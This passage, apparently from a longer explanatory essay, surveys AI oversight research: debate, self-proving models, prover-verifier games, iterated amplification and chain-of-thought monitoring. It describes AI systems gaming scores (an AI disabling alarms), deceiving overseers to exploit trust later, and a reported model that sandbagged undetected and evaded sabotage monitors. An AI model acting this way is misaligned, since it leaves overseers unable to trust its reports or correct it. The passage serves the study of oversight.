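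Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way training adjusts a model. They say scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their experiments can't rule that out, since they used small models and short debates. The smallest prover hardly changed during training, so the results provide little evidence about what a prover would do once it had learned to pursue the reward. Guan and Hou don't claim that the results refute the theory. They didn't measure obfuscation or build arguments with hidden flaws to test for it.

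Other recent debate experiments deal with judges that approve wrong answers, which is a different problem from an opponent that can't locate an error. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that when a model was trained on mathematics directly for a judge's approval, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell, and that debate reduced this problem. *debate with self play best of n optimization* found that adding rounds of debate helped when models had learned to exploit the judge. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often trained AIs produce obfuscated arguments, or a successful training run with prover-estimator debate.

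## Models trained to prove their answers: what the experiments show

In Guan and Hou's experiments, larger language models judged the debates, and neither side learned much. Training has worked better when the judge is a short program that people have proved correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, which they call self-proving models, to answer a question and then prove the answer to such a program. Their test case was the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers.

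### A divisor and its proof

Suppose A claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. B can easily confirm that 53 divides both, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53. There might still be a larger common divisor. But

53 = 212 − 159,

and any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides their difference. Nothing larger than 53 divides 53, so 53 is the greatest.

The same argument works for any two numbers x₀ and x₁. A sends its answer y together with two whole numbers z₀ and z₁, which may be negative. B accepts if y divides both x₀ and x₁ and

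y = z₀x₀ + z₁x₁.

The greatest common divisor of 46 and 39 is 1, and the proof is the pair −11 and 13, because −11 × 46 + 13 × 39 = 1. By Bézout's identity, every right answer has such a proof, and no wrong answer has one. B needs two multiplications, one addition and two divisions to check a proof.

Wrong answers have short refutations too, since the right answer and its proof show that any other answer is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the checker consult people, but their main results on prover-estimator debate also concern questions whose "yes" and "no" answers both have checkable proofs.

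B doesn't really need A here, because Euclid's method of repeated division quickly finds both the divisor and its proof. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can learn to write proofs, not whether proofs can help B do something it couldn't do alone.

### One answer or the average answer

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy over many questions, which tells a user little about any particular answer. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) describes a network, working with numbers in base 1000, that predicted 1 for pairs whose greatest common divisor was 31, 37, 41, 43 or 47. About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a network with this fault can have good average accuracy and still be wrong whenever the answer is 31.

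Asking for a proof would expose each of these errors. If 31 divides both numbers, it also divides every sum of their multiples, so no integers z₀ and z₁ can make that sum equal 1.

Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as

Pr[V accepts the model's answer and proof],

where V is the checking program and the question comes at random from a fixed distribution. V may question the model over several rounds, although for divisors it just reads one message. If V accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, a model with verifiability β must be right at least β − s of the time. For divisors s is 0.

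Soundness and completeness are both properties of V. Once proved, soundness holds for every question and against every model, even one with access to V's code and unlimited computing power. Completeness means only that some honest prover can convince V of every right answer, and training may not produce that prover. Verifiability is a property of the trained model, and it is only an average. Researchers can measure how often the model succeeds on typical questions, but it may do much worse on others.

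### How the networks learned to write proofs

Amit and colleagues used two training methods. In transcript learning, the network imitates proofs that an honest prover wrote in advance. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback (RLVF), the network writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces those that the verifier V accepts. RLVF needs no example proofs, but the network must occasionally produce a proof that V accepts from the start, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

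Another experiment used a version of transcript learning in which each example includes the first few steps of Euclid's method. Euclid's method takes five divisions for 46 and 39, and a network that has to output the coefficients −11 and 13 immediately must do equivalent work internally.

The networks had 6.3 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has. Amit and colleagues trained them on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

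| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Learning to prove answers lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. After plain transcript learning, V rejected 39.7% of the answers. Only 1.2% of all answers were wrong, so about 97% of the rejected ones were right. Even for the best network, nearly two-thirds of the rejected answers were right.

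The RLVF run took more than a month on one machine, while each run trained on example proofs with intermediate steps took about 75 minutes. The exact gain from RLVF is unclear, because the paper's text reports a rise from 40% to 79.3%, which doesn't match the table.

Every network that Amit and colleagues tested proved more answers than it could have by only copying the steps in the examples it had seen. Some pairs need more divisions than the examples showed, and a network that could only copy those steps would fail on all of them.

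For harder problems, there may be no honest prover available to write the examples. Amit and colleagues suggest starting from the proof and working backwards to the question. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p and the factors of p − 1. Finding those factors from p is generally hard. It is much easier to choose the factors first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Starting from 2, 3 and 5 gives 31, which is prime. However, the network may learn patterns specific to the program that made the examples and fail on questions from elsewhere.

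Transcript learning also provably works under certain conditions, with a number of examples proportional to C²/ε², where C is the maximum length of the proof and ε is the allowed failure rate. Doubling the maximum proof length therefore quadruples the bound. But this guarantee assumes that the training objective has no local peaks where training could get stuck, which is generally false for neural networks. The method also needs a separate model for each kind of question.

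### Proofs that cover every input

A claim about a common divisor covers only two numbers, but some networks have learned to prove claims about infinitely many cases. Such proofs are closer to what an overseer would need to verify that a program has no faults.

*Self-Supervised Learning to Prove Equivalence Between Straight-Line Programs via Rewrite Rules* (2021) describes a model that proves that two programs without loops or branches always produce the same result. The model turns one program into the other through a sequence of permitted changes, such as replacing a + b with b + a. A checker only has to confirm that each change follows a rule. With ordinary supervised training, the model succeeded on 75% of its target dataset. When the researchers let it attempt new pairs and trained it on the most useful successes, this rose to 97%. The number of pairs it proved with more than ten changes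 rose from 176 for an early version to 691.

These short proofs are possible because the rules of algebra hold for all values of a and b, so nobody has to try the values one by one. Nobody has comparable rules for showing that an essay is original. Failing to find a sequence doesn't show that the programs differ; showing that requires an input on which they give different results.

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) goes further and proves claims about trained networks themselves. The networks are small blocks inside three language models. Each block runs in a loop for a set number of steps and answers yes-or-no questions about people by following chains of statements. The block learned the task in 23 training runs, and the researchers proved that each of these 23 blocks answers correctly for any number of statements, provided that the statements don't form a circle and the question is about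 two different people. They also checked nine of the proofs in Lean.

The checks rejected all five blocks that had failed to learn. One of them had answered all 3,000 random tests correctly when the researchers let it run until it settled. But the language model reads the block's answer before it settles, when it was still wrong on chains of four or more statements, so tests that let the block settle could not have caught the error.

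The tax office wanted this kind of certificate for its network, but the block is much simpler. The proofs assume that the block receives the right input, and the researchers could measure, but not prove, how reliably the rest of the language model provides it. They also widened their method of proof three times after seeing which blocks it had missed. That doesn't weaken the proofs, but the score of 23 out of 23 is therefore not a fair estimate of how the method would do on new blocks.

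### Checkers that have to learn

For most tasks nobody can write the verifier V, so in 2021 Anil and colleagues proposed training one alongside the prover, which they called a prover-verifier game. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) describes a version in which the prover sends a single message and the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. The verifier earns reward for judging the claim correctly, and the prover earns reward for convincing the verifier.

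The result depends on who commits to a strategy first. If 60% of the claims are true and the prover commits first, it does best to send the same empty message with every claim. The verifier then does best to accept every claim, since it will be right 60% of the time, and the prover wins every round. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with the prover sending empty messages and the verifier ignoring them, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if the verifier commits first to accepting only claims with valid proofs, the prover does best to supply a proof whenever it can.

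According to *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026), equilibria correspond exactly to complete and sound proof systems for NP-type proofs only when the verifier commits to its strategy first. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither side has reason to change. Hammond and Adam-Day show that this correspondence depends on restrictions, including a prover that never acts at random. Without them, the correspondence can fail in either direction. Prover-estimator debate instead needs the prover to commit first.

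Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used such a game to train models from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution were slower and less accurate than with the original model's solutions.

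Amit and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a widely used method, as an implementation of RLVF. But a checker that just compares the final answer with a stored one works only on questions somebody has already solved. It also doesn't reward the model for writing a solution that others could check.

To get checkable solutions, Kirchner and colleagues repeated two steps over several rounds.

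1. They trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and from all earlier rounds.
2. They trained the prover in two roles. As the "helpful" prover it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that did.

The helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and the contractors found its solutions easier to judge. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and much more often correct. It was still less accurate than the model trained on answers alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this gap a legibility tax.

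The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. GPT-4 could usually still find a bad step, but the rest of the solution looked increasingly sound. The contractors also missed more of the errors in later rounds, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the study was a pilot with design flaws.

### How hard the learned verifier is to fool

Kirchner and colleagues then used three different rewards to train new sneaky provers solely to fool the finished verifiers. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers trained with about a hundredth of the prover's computation. Against verifiers trained with a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept working until round 4.

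Training had problems both when the verifier was much smaller than the prover and when it was the same size. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier with equal computing power didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause. If their suspicion is right, B should be wary of using a copy of A as its only judge.

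These results give B a much weaker guarantee than Bézout's identity does. No amount of training will produce a valid proof that 51 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159. The learned verifiers only became harder to fool, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete. An attacker who trains for more than 8,000 steps, or in a different way, might still fool them.

More recent models have the same weakness when they grade written proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) had Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B grade the same olympiad proofs repeatedly, and measured how often all of a model's verdicts on a proof agreed. The rate fell slowly as the number of verdicts rose from one to seven. Some fall is inevitable for any inconsistent grader, because more verdicts have more chances to disagree, but an exact checker would never disagree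 with itself. If A can submit a doubtful proof to an inconsistent grader several times, the proof needs to pass only once. B could require all seven verdicts to be favourable, which would reject more bad proofs but also more good ones, and wouldn't help with a mistake that the grader makes every time.

### Judging an answer and explaining its faults

An overseer wants to know whether a model can point out the flaws it notices. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) proposes a way to measure this. The model writes several answers to a question, and the researchers compare three figures:

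- G, the average quality of the answers;
- D, the quality of the best answer according to a model trained to judge whether answers are open to criticism;
- C, the quality of the answer whose critique is the least severe.

If D is higher than C, the model can recognise bad answers but cannot, or will not, explain what is wrong with them. This gap would directly measure the problem Christiano posed, because the critique should serve as a negative certificate but would fail to convey what the model has detected.

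On simple tasks C was higher than D, but this doesn't show that the critiques expressed all of the models' knowledge. C benefited from human judgement, because a person checked whether each critique was valid. The judging model used to measure D had no such help, and its verdicts didn't fully match even the human labels in its training data. The researchers therefore propose a fairer version of C in which a model predicts how helpful a critique is and no person checks it. They expect the two versions to agree for very large models, because predicting what people find helpful should become easy.

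Experiments with debate have also had mixed results. Hammond and Adam-Day describe a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which judges did better with two debaters than with a single adviser, but only slightly better than with no help. Kenton and colleagues suggested that this was partly because they hadn't trained the debaters. Later that year, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and found that training made judges more accurate in debates but not with a single adviser. The trained debaters also used more quotations.

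According to Kirchner and colleagues, most of these debate experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read. This setting is favourable partly because a program can confirm that a quotation appears in the story, which gives the debaters small certificates to offer. This check doesn't prove that the passage answers the question, but it stops a debater from inventing evidence. The debaters' advantage was access to the text rather than greater ability, so the results may not carry over to an AI that reasons better than its judge.

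### Tasks with no known proof on one side

Most of these experiments used tasks in which a good answer has a short proof, or something close to one. Hammond and Adam-Day tested two tasks whose answers are harder to prove briefly. One is deciding whether two graphs (networks of dots and lines) have the same shape. The other is deciding whether a piece of code does what its description requires.

| Claim | Short proof that it is true | Short proof that it is false | Judge in the experiments |
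|---|---|---|---|
| y is the greatest common divisor | Two whole numbers | The right divisor and its proof | Exact program |
| Two programs are equivalent | Sequence of permitted changes, if one exists | An input with different results | Exact program |
| A solution to a school maths problem is correct | The worked steps | The wrong step | Learned model or hurried person |
| Two graphs have the same shape | List that matches their dots | None known for every pair | Learned model |
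| Code meets an informal description | None known in general | An input on which it fails | Learned model |

The test for the two socks of different colours also works for two graphs with different shapes. A verifier that can't tell the graphs apart picks one at random, shuffles the names of its dots and asks the prover which one it started with. The verifier has to ask a question, so the single message in Anil and colleagues' game isn't enough. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore let the two sides exchange many messages. In principle this extends the game from NP to all of PSPACE, but only if the provers have unlimited computing power and training finds the right strategies.

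Code is the more realistic case. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that nobody can turn the description into a formal specification, so there is no exact checker. The prover can offer explanations and answer questions, but the claim that the code works covers every possible input, and a single bad input refutes it. Claims that an essay is original or a contract is sound are similar in this respect. Self-proving models don't cover such cases because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they are for computations that already have interactive proofs.

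A learned verifier can attempt these tasks, but only with a weaker guarantee. If training minimises its average error, it will usually be right about new code, though a prover may still be able to fool it with particular faulty programs. Hammond and Adam-Day would prefer to minimise the worst error on any program. Developers can calculate the worst error only for the examples they have, which may not include the program that fools the verifier.

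To train a verifier for originality, B would also need correctly labelled examples, as Kirchner and colleagues did for their verifier. B could get essays it knew to be original by commissioning them from writers it watched at work, and it could make the copies itself. But, as with an accuser, training would push A towards the kinds of copying that the verifier missed.

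## Iterated amplification: an overseer built from the previous agent

People can label examples for a verifier only when they can judge the answers themselves. Iterated amplification is Christiano's plan for overseeing an AI whose answers people cannot judge unaided. A person works with many copies of the current AI on questions that neither could answer alone, and developers use the team's answers to train the next AI. Copies of that AI then join the person in a stronger team. In each round, the team is the overseer B, and the AI it helps train is the agent A.

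### One round of the scheme

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Developers can't train an AI on the results, because each takes ten years to arrive. But a person can ask one copy of the current AI to compare the costs of the two designs, another to compare their usefulness and a third to look for risks. Each question can be split further, for example by comparing construction and maintenance costs separately. The person then weighs the answers and chooses a design.

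This step is amplification. In the next step, distillation, developers train a new agent to give the team's answer without consulting anyone. If Aₖ is the current agent and Bₖ is the person working with copies of it, Bₖ trains Aₖ₊₁, whose copies become part of Bₖ₊₁.

The first agent answers at random, so it gives the person no useful help, and the second agent learns only the simple answers that the person can give alone. With the second agent's help, the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the third agent learns, and so on. Ten copies of an agent working together can teach the next agent something even if they do only 10% better than one copy.

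Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy tasks. In one, the agent sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 shuffles. A short program took the person's role and split up the questions. For example, it split the question of where an item lands after 20 shuffles into where it lands after 10 and where an item in that position lands after 10 more.

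The agents learned all five tasks almost as quickly as agents trained on correct answers. Amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for the ordinary method. Learning to divide a problem can therefore need much less supervision than learning to solve it from examples. But every task had a known method of division, so the results don't show that people can divide a problem like the transit one.

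The agent was always less accurate than the team it imitated. The team was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the agent was on the simpler questions those depended on, because the team needed several correct answers at once.

### Where informed oversight comes in

In these experiments the agent imitated the team's answers. For many important applications, Christiano and colleagues expect developers to learn a scoring rule from the team instead and train the agent to maximise its score. In an online discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai asked why scores were necessary if the team could demonstrate good answers. Christiano replied that an agent limited to imitation probably couldn't compete with agents that other developers train for reward.

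The original problem returns when the AI is trained on scores. Suppose a company rewards an AI for protecting its network, and gives it a high score whenever the company sees no sign of an attack. The AI can earn that score by disabling the alarms. The team may be more capable than the AI in general, but the AI was trained on a huge amount of data and may have picked up patterns that no member of the team knows about.

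Wei Dai suggested that the team give a low score to any action it doesn't understand, since a later team could understand more. Christiano objected that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time a team could discover them, the next agent would have found better actions that work for even more obscure reasons. B also can't divide actions into those it understands and those it doesn't, because every action has some consequences that B can foresee and others that it can't.

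Asking the agent to explain each action has the same weakness as asking it for reports, because the agent has no reason to reveal what is wrong with an action. The agent may also have learned something only as a complicated pattern in its training data that it can't explain.

If the team costs ten times as much to run as the agent, developers who have the team score more than one in ten of the agent's outputs will spend more on scoring than on running the agent.

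### What an unlimited tree could answer

If every helper could consult further helpers without limit, the team would be a tree of people answering each other's questions, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a practical version in which the first person has a budget of n consultations to share among the helpers. HCH is the limit as n grows. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) explains that if each agent imitates its team perfectly, the agents' answers approach those of HCH.

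Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game that lasts at most 100 moves. One person lists the legal moves and asks a helper about each resulting position. The helpers do the same with helpers of their own until the game is over and anyone can read the score. With 30 legal moves in each position, the tree has 30¹⁰⁰ endings, but nobody asks more than 30 questions. Deciding who wins such games is a typical PSPACE problem. Irving and colleagues point out that PSPACE is exactly what recursion of polynomial depth can compute, so in theory amplification can answer the same questions as debate.

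*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves that amplification covers PSPACE under three strong assumptions: the person can reliably carry out any polynomial-time procedure; the model has no limit on what it can compute, and training finds the best possible version of it; and the person can consult the model during training.

The proof uses a computation whose memory always fits on one page. When the person receives a page, they read off the result if the computation has finished. Otherwise, they carry out one step, write the new page, ask the model for the final result from there, and give its answer as their own. A perfectly trained model agrees with the person on every page, so its answer for the last page is right. Its answer for the page before must then be right too, and so on back to the first.

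A sequel, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result to EXP, the class of questions a computer can answer in exponential time, which includes all of PSPACE. The computer's memory may be far too large for anyone to read, so each person works out only one symbol of it. To find the symbol at position j after step i, they need only a few facts about the memory after step i − 1. All the questions stay short, but the tree may be exponentially deep.

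These proofs describe an ideal agent that nobody can build. A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argues that if P and PSPACE differ, no practical machine can match the ideal agent, so safety arguments about it don't establish that a real agent is safe. Another reader replies that complexity classes are only an analogy for what people can do. For example, a person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete logic puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. This reader still finds it useful to know what perfect training would produce.

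Irving and colleagues also call their complexity results "analogies only". The proofs show that the team's knowledge would not limit a perfectly trained agent, but they don't show how a real agent would fall short, which depends on the task. Two searches illustrate this. Their calculations are worked examples, not published results.

### Searching a million documents

Suppose B has to decide whether an essay copies any book in a library of a million. The person divides the library among 100 helpers, who each divide their 10,000 books among 100 more. Each of those asks 100 readers to compare one book with the essay. The tree is only three levels deep, but it makes

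100³ = 1,000,000

comparisons. Each helper reports copying if anyone below does.

Suppose a reader wrongly reports copying once in a million comparisons. The chance that an original essay gets through without a false report is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37.

The tree therefore accuses an original essay about 63% of the time, even though the individual readers are extremely accurate.

A report of copying names a book, so the person can easily fix this by asking another reader to compare that book with the essay. If the second reader is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, the chance of a false accusation falls to about one in a million.

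Missed copies are harder to correct. If a reader overlooks a copied book 1% of the time, the tree will miss it 1% of the time, and nobody will know which comparison to repeat. B could have three readers compare every book and take the majority verdict. This would reduce the chance of a miss to about 0.03% but would take three million comparisons.

Christiano proposed this kind of voting as a regular part of amplification, to stop errors from accumulating over many rounds. If each agent errs independently with probability ε, a majority of three errs with probability about 3ε².

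*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how well this can work. The researchers gave language models a 20-disk puzzle that takes more than a million steps, and had them vote on each step. After the first three rounds of voting, the number of undecided steps fell exponentially, and the system finished without an error. But a few steps needed far more votes than the rest, which the researchers consider a possible cause for concern. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the copies make.

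The puzzle also has a definite right move at each step, but Christiano notes that agents answering open questions may give different answers that are all good. Suppose each agent picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one. If agents with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, no vote can reduce the error rate below 1%. A bad agent that is much cleverer than the others might also persuade them to vote for its answer.

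### Protecting the team from bad inputs

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the danger that a text, such as a misleading argument or a threat, might turn one member of the team against its purpose. That member could then pass the text to others. The more copies a search uses, the more likely at least one of them is to come across such a text.

Christiano's remedy is to limit how much each member can see. He guesses that a member who can receive only 10⁸ different inputs would probably be safe, and that one who can receive 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. These limits correspond to about 10 and 38 words of ordinary English. With only 10⁸ possible inputs, developers could in principle record the member's response to each one and check them all for dangerous responses.

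A reader who sees ten words at a time can find a copied phrase but will have trouble recognising a copied argument. People rely on knowledge that they can apply to a whole page but can't break into small rules. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* therefore concludes that people under this limit have to work out explicit instructions for how to reason, and that the AI learns from those instructions instead of from ordinary human judgement. The limit makes the team safer but also makes the agent more likely to know something the team doesn't.

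### Searching 2⁸⁰ strings

In Christiano's toy version of plagiarism, a cheating agent picks a string z and outputs y = O(zxx). B would need z to prove the cheating, and there are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible strings. With 100 branches per level, the tree needs 13 levels to cover them all, because 12 levels cover only 10²⁴.

Nobody could run a tree that size, but amplification is supposed to make running it unnecessary. The first agent checks a single string. After one round, its successor answers in one quick step whether any of 100 strings would produce y. The next agent does the same for 10,000 strings, and after 13 rounds an agent does it for all of them.

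If every distillation succeeded, B could also find z. It would ask whether each of 100 blocks of strings contains z, divide the block that does into 100 smaller ones, and repeat. This would take at most 1,300 quick questions, so it would be a fast way to invert O. If O is a one-way function that is secure at this size, no such method exists, so at least one of the 13 distillations must fail.

B might not notice the failure. For the agent that answers for blocks of a trillion strings, only about one block in 1.2 trillion contains z. If B tests it on random blocks, an agent that always answers "no" will agree with its team on practically every test. B can expose this by choosing z, computing y and asking about a block that contains z. The test would show that the distillation failed, but it wouldn't help B make the next attempt succeed.

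Debate needs fewer steps than a tree, because an opponent that knows z can name it immediately. Irving and colleagues compare the two methods on choosing a holiday destination, where two statements can settle the debate but the depth of the tree has to grow with the logarithm of the number of destinations. They suggest training the team's questioner to look for the agent's mistakes, which would remove this difference. But in the search for z, this would help only if the questioner could find z, and copies of an earlier agent have no better way to find it than B does.

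### Learning what the agent knows

B wouldn't have to search for z if it could read z in the agent's memory. Christiano's condition of ascription universality describes an overseer that is better informed than any given computation, including one whose knowledge never appears in its output.

To apply the condition, B first has to decide what a computation "believes". A chess program behaves as if it believes bishops move diagonally, although it never states this. There may be several reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs to a program, and the overseer has to be better informed than the program under all of them. The overseer's own beliefs are the answers it gives when asked.

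To make "better informed" precise, let E be our own expectations, E₁ the overseer's and E₂ those ascribed to the agent. The overseer dominates the agent if

E[ X | Φ(E₁, E₂) ] = E[ E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂) ]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a network is under attack at 30% and the agent puts it at 80%. If the condition holds, then even after learning both figures we would estimate 30%, because we expect the overseer to have taken into account everything useful that the agent noticed.

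This would supply what the original argument for a stronger overseer was missing. For example, if A proposed a computer design with a backdoor, B would know about it. Christiano wants this from an overseer with only slightly more computing power than the agent, because otherwise oversight would take too much computation.

The condition depends on whose expectations E stands for. An overseer that doesn't know some fact we know can't satisfy the condition from our point of view. Christiano regards the definition as preliminary, and its least precise part is which ways of ascribing beliefs count as reasonable.

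Examining the finished agent may not be enough either. Training could produce something like a huge table of answers, some of them harmful, with no reasoning inside to inspect. The knowledge that made those answers harmful would then be in the process that filled the table, so B would have to examine that process too.

Cryptography also seems to rule out the strongest form of the condition, that an efficient overseer be better informed than every network. This follows from ARC's negative result on backdoors if a hidden trigger counts as part of a network's knowledge. An efficient overseer might still be better informed than networks produced by ordinary training.

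### Is this reverse engineering?

Wei Dai asked whether informed oversight would amount to reverse engineering the agent. If so, he thought amplification had little chance of competing with ordinary machine learning. Developers train networks because they can't write equally good programs by hand. If a team could work out how a trained network does its job, it could write the program itself. He thought people who "program" in this restricted way would probably do worse than people who program freely, who already do worse than machine learning.

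The discussion used the example of an AI that proves theorems as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did, using intuitions he often couldn't justify. To be better informed than this AI, the team might have to discover how its intuitions work. Wei Dai suspected that this effort could grow much faster than the effort of running the AI, perhaps faster than any polynomial. That would conflict with Christiano's assumption that the overseer needs only slightly more computing power.

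Christiano replied that B may use an intuition because it works. If the AI's guesses about theorems keep turning out to be true, the team can conclude that the method produces true statements and trust the next guess without knowing how the method works. B needs to do more only when the intuition also contains facts that B can't check against the evidence that made it trustworthy. For example, an AI might make true statements to gain B's trust and exploit it later. B would need to know about this plan, but the AI's perfect record wouldn't reveal it.

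B therefore has to know what facts the agent knows, but not everything about how the agent works. Christiano gives the example of linear regression, a standard method for fitting a straight line to data. The fitted line probably doesn't reflect any facts that its user doesn't know, yet fitting it is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

Wei Dai was not fully satisfied, because an AI that is truthful only about claims B can check has the same record as one that is always truthful. B might therefore think it nearly 50% likely that its AI is the first kind, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relies on such judgements many times. Christiano questioned that figure and added that untruthful answers to uncheckable questions would be catastrophic only if the AI were deliberately trying to push the system off course.

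Christiano's reply shows that oversight needn't take as much work as full reverse engineering. But linear regression is an easy case because there is nothing to hide. For an AI that has learned to plan, B still needs a way to find out whether the plan includes deceiving B. The definition of universality states this requirement but doesn't provide a method for meeting it.

### An interactive proof for distillation

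Another proposal adapts ARC's attacker-defender game by giving the defender a powerful but untrusted AI to question, and it doesn't require B to understand the distilled agent. Let g be the trusted team, which is too slow for everyday use, and f a fast network that the AI claims is equivalent. The two give the same yes-or-no answers except perhaps on a few inputs, where a wrong answer could be disastrous. B has to catch a randomly chosen bad input x.

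B assumes that g belongs to a known class of functions, each of which has an n²-bit description. The procedure has three steps.

1. B asks g about n³ random inputs. The candidates are all the functions in the class that give the same answers as g on every one of these inputs.
2. The AI tells B how many candidates there are and gives an interactive proof that the number is right.
3. When a new input x arrives, B asks the AI to prove that at least 99% of the candidates agree with f on x. If the AI can't do this, or has ever broken the rules, B flags x and doesn't rely on f's answer.

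Suppose n is 10,000, so that the description has 100 million bits and B makes a trillion tests. A function that is wrong on at least one input in 10,000 passes all of them with probability about e^(−100,000,000). There are only 2^(100,000,000) functions in the class, so the chance that any such function passes is negligible. Every candidate is therefore wrong on fewer than one input in 10,000.

So on at least 99% of inputs, at least 99% of the candidates agree with g. If f gives a wrong answer on a randomly chosen x, then with 99% probability at most 1% of the candidates agree with f on x. The AI then can't prove that 99% agree, so B flags x. If f is always right, B flags at most 1% of inputs.

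Interactive proofs about human judgement are usually difficult because they would have to examine how people reach their judgements. The method avoids this by having B ask the people in the team its questions and record their answers before the proof starts. The proof is then only about programs and a fixed list of answers.

But the AI has to count candidates among 2^(100,000,000) functions, and nobody knows how to do this with a feasible amount of computation. The helper avoids ARC's negative result only because it has unlimited computing power, which no real AI has. B would also have to consult the slow team a trillion times.

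The guarantee also covers only bad inputs that arise by chance. If the AI could choose x, it could look for an input on which most of the candidates are wrong. And B needs the AI's help with every new input, although one message per input is enough if B sends its random numbers in advance.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

In practice, companies use a simpler source of information about what an AI knows. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan uses the term amplified oversight for methods, including debate, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. The aim is for people to judge an output as well as they would if they understood all the AI's reasons for producing it. One critic objects that this approach assumes alignment in many places, for instance by relying on a debate partner or judge that wants to find the truth. A similar objection applies to amplification, because a team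 of copies that all want to hide something won't report it.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes that it is going to copy an essay from a particular book, its reasoning contains the negative certificate B needs. B can get it without searching or rewarding the model for confessing. A log of the books a model opened provides similar evidence, but the chain of thought may also show how the model used them.

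Reading the model's reasoning works only as long as the model writes down what matters. If B lowers the score whenever the reasoning reveals something bad, training will favour models that leave it out, just as it favours agents that don't admit bad actions in their reports. B could ignore the reasoning when it scores outputs and read it only to investigate. But training still wouldn't reward the model for writing complete reasoning, so B would depend on the model continuing to do so.

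OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

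OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which the model was instructed to hide its behaviour. It found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model also reveals less to its monitors. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

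Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling monitoring of how AI thinks valuable but "fragile". It is fragile partly because a model doesn't have to reason in words. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers of a network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything.

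The safety experts in Fortune's report were more worried about the example Astra sets than about Astra itself. They fear that other companies will take the technique further, until people can't follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. Without readable reasoning, B would have to extract what the agent knows from the network's internal computation, a task Wei Dai compared to reverse engineering.
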